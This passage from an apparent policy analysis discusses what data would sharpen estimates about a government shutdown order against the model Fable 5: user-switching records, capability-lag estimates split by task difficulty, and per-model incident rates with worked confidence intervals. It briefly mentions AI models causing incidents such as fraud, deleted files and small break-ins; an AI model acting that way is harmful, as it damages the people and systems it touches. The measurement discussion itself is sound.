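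### What data would narrow the range

The easiest gap to fill is the lack of data on user switching. A service such as OpenRouter could track the accounts that used Fable 5 before the shutdown and publish anonymized data on which models they used each day and how many returned to Fable 5. Comparing them with accounts that had never used Fable 5 would separate the effect of the order from the effect of GLM-5.2's launch. Companies that host several developers' models could do the same for business customers, who probably switch more slowly but spend much more.

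Estimates of the capability lag would be more useful if AISI and CAISI published them separately for easy and hard tasks. The lag could be four months on hacking puzzles but a year on complete attacks, and the lag on complete attacks matters more for a restriction meant to prevent catastrophes. Public release dates can also mislead, because a company may use a model internally for months before anyone outside can test it.

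Incident rates by model would be the best evidence about the safety differential, but they are the hardest to get. They require reports that name the model involved, records of how much each model was used, and some assurance that all developers report equally fully. The number of incidents needed is fairly modest. If an open model's rate per unit of use appeared to be three times a closed model's, 20 independent incidents for each would give a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of about 1.6 to 5.6. With 100 for each, the interval would narrow to about 2.3 to 4.0, enough to rule out most of the differentials in the table for the shutdown. These would have to be minor incidents such as fraud, deleted files or small break-ins, and a model that causes three times as many of those may not be three times as likely to cause a catastrophe.
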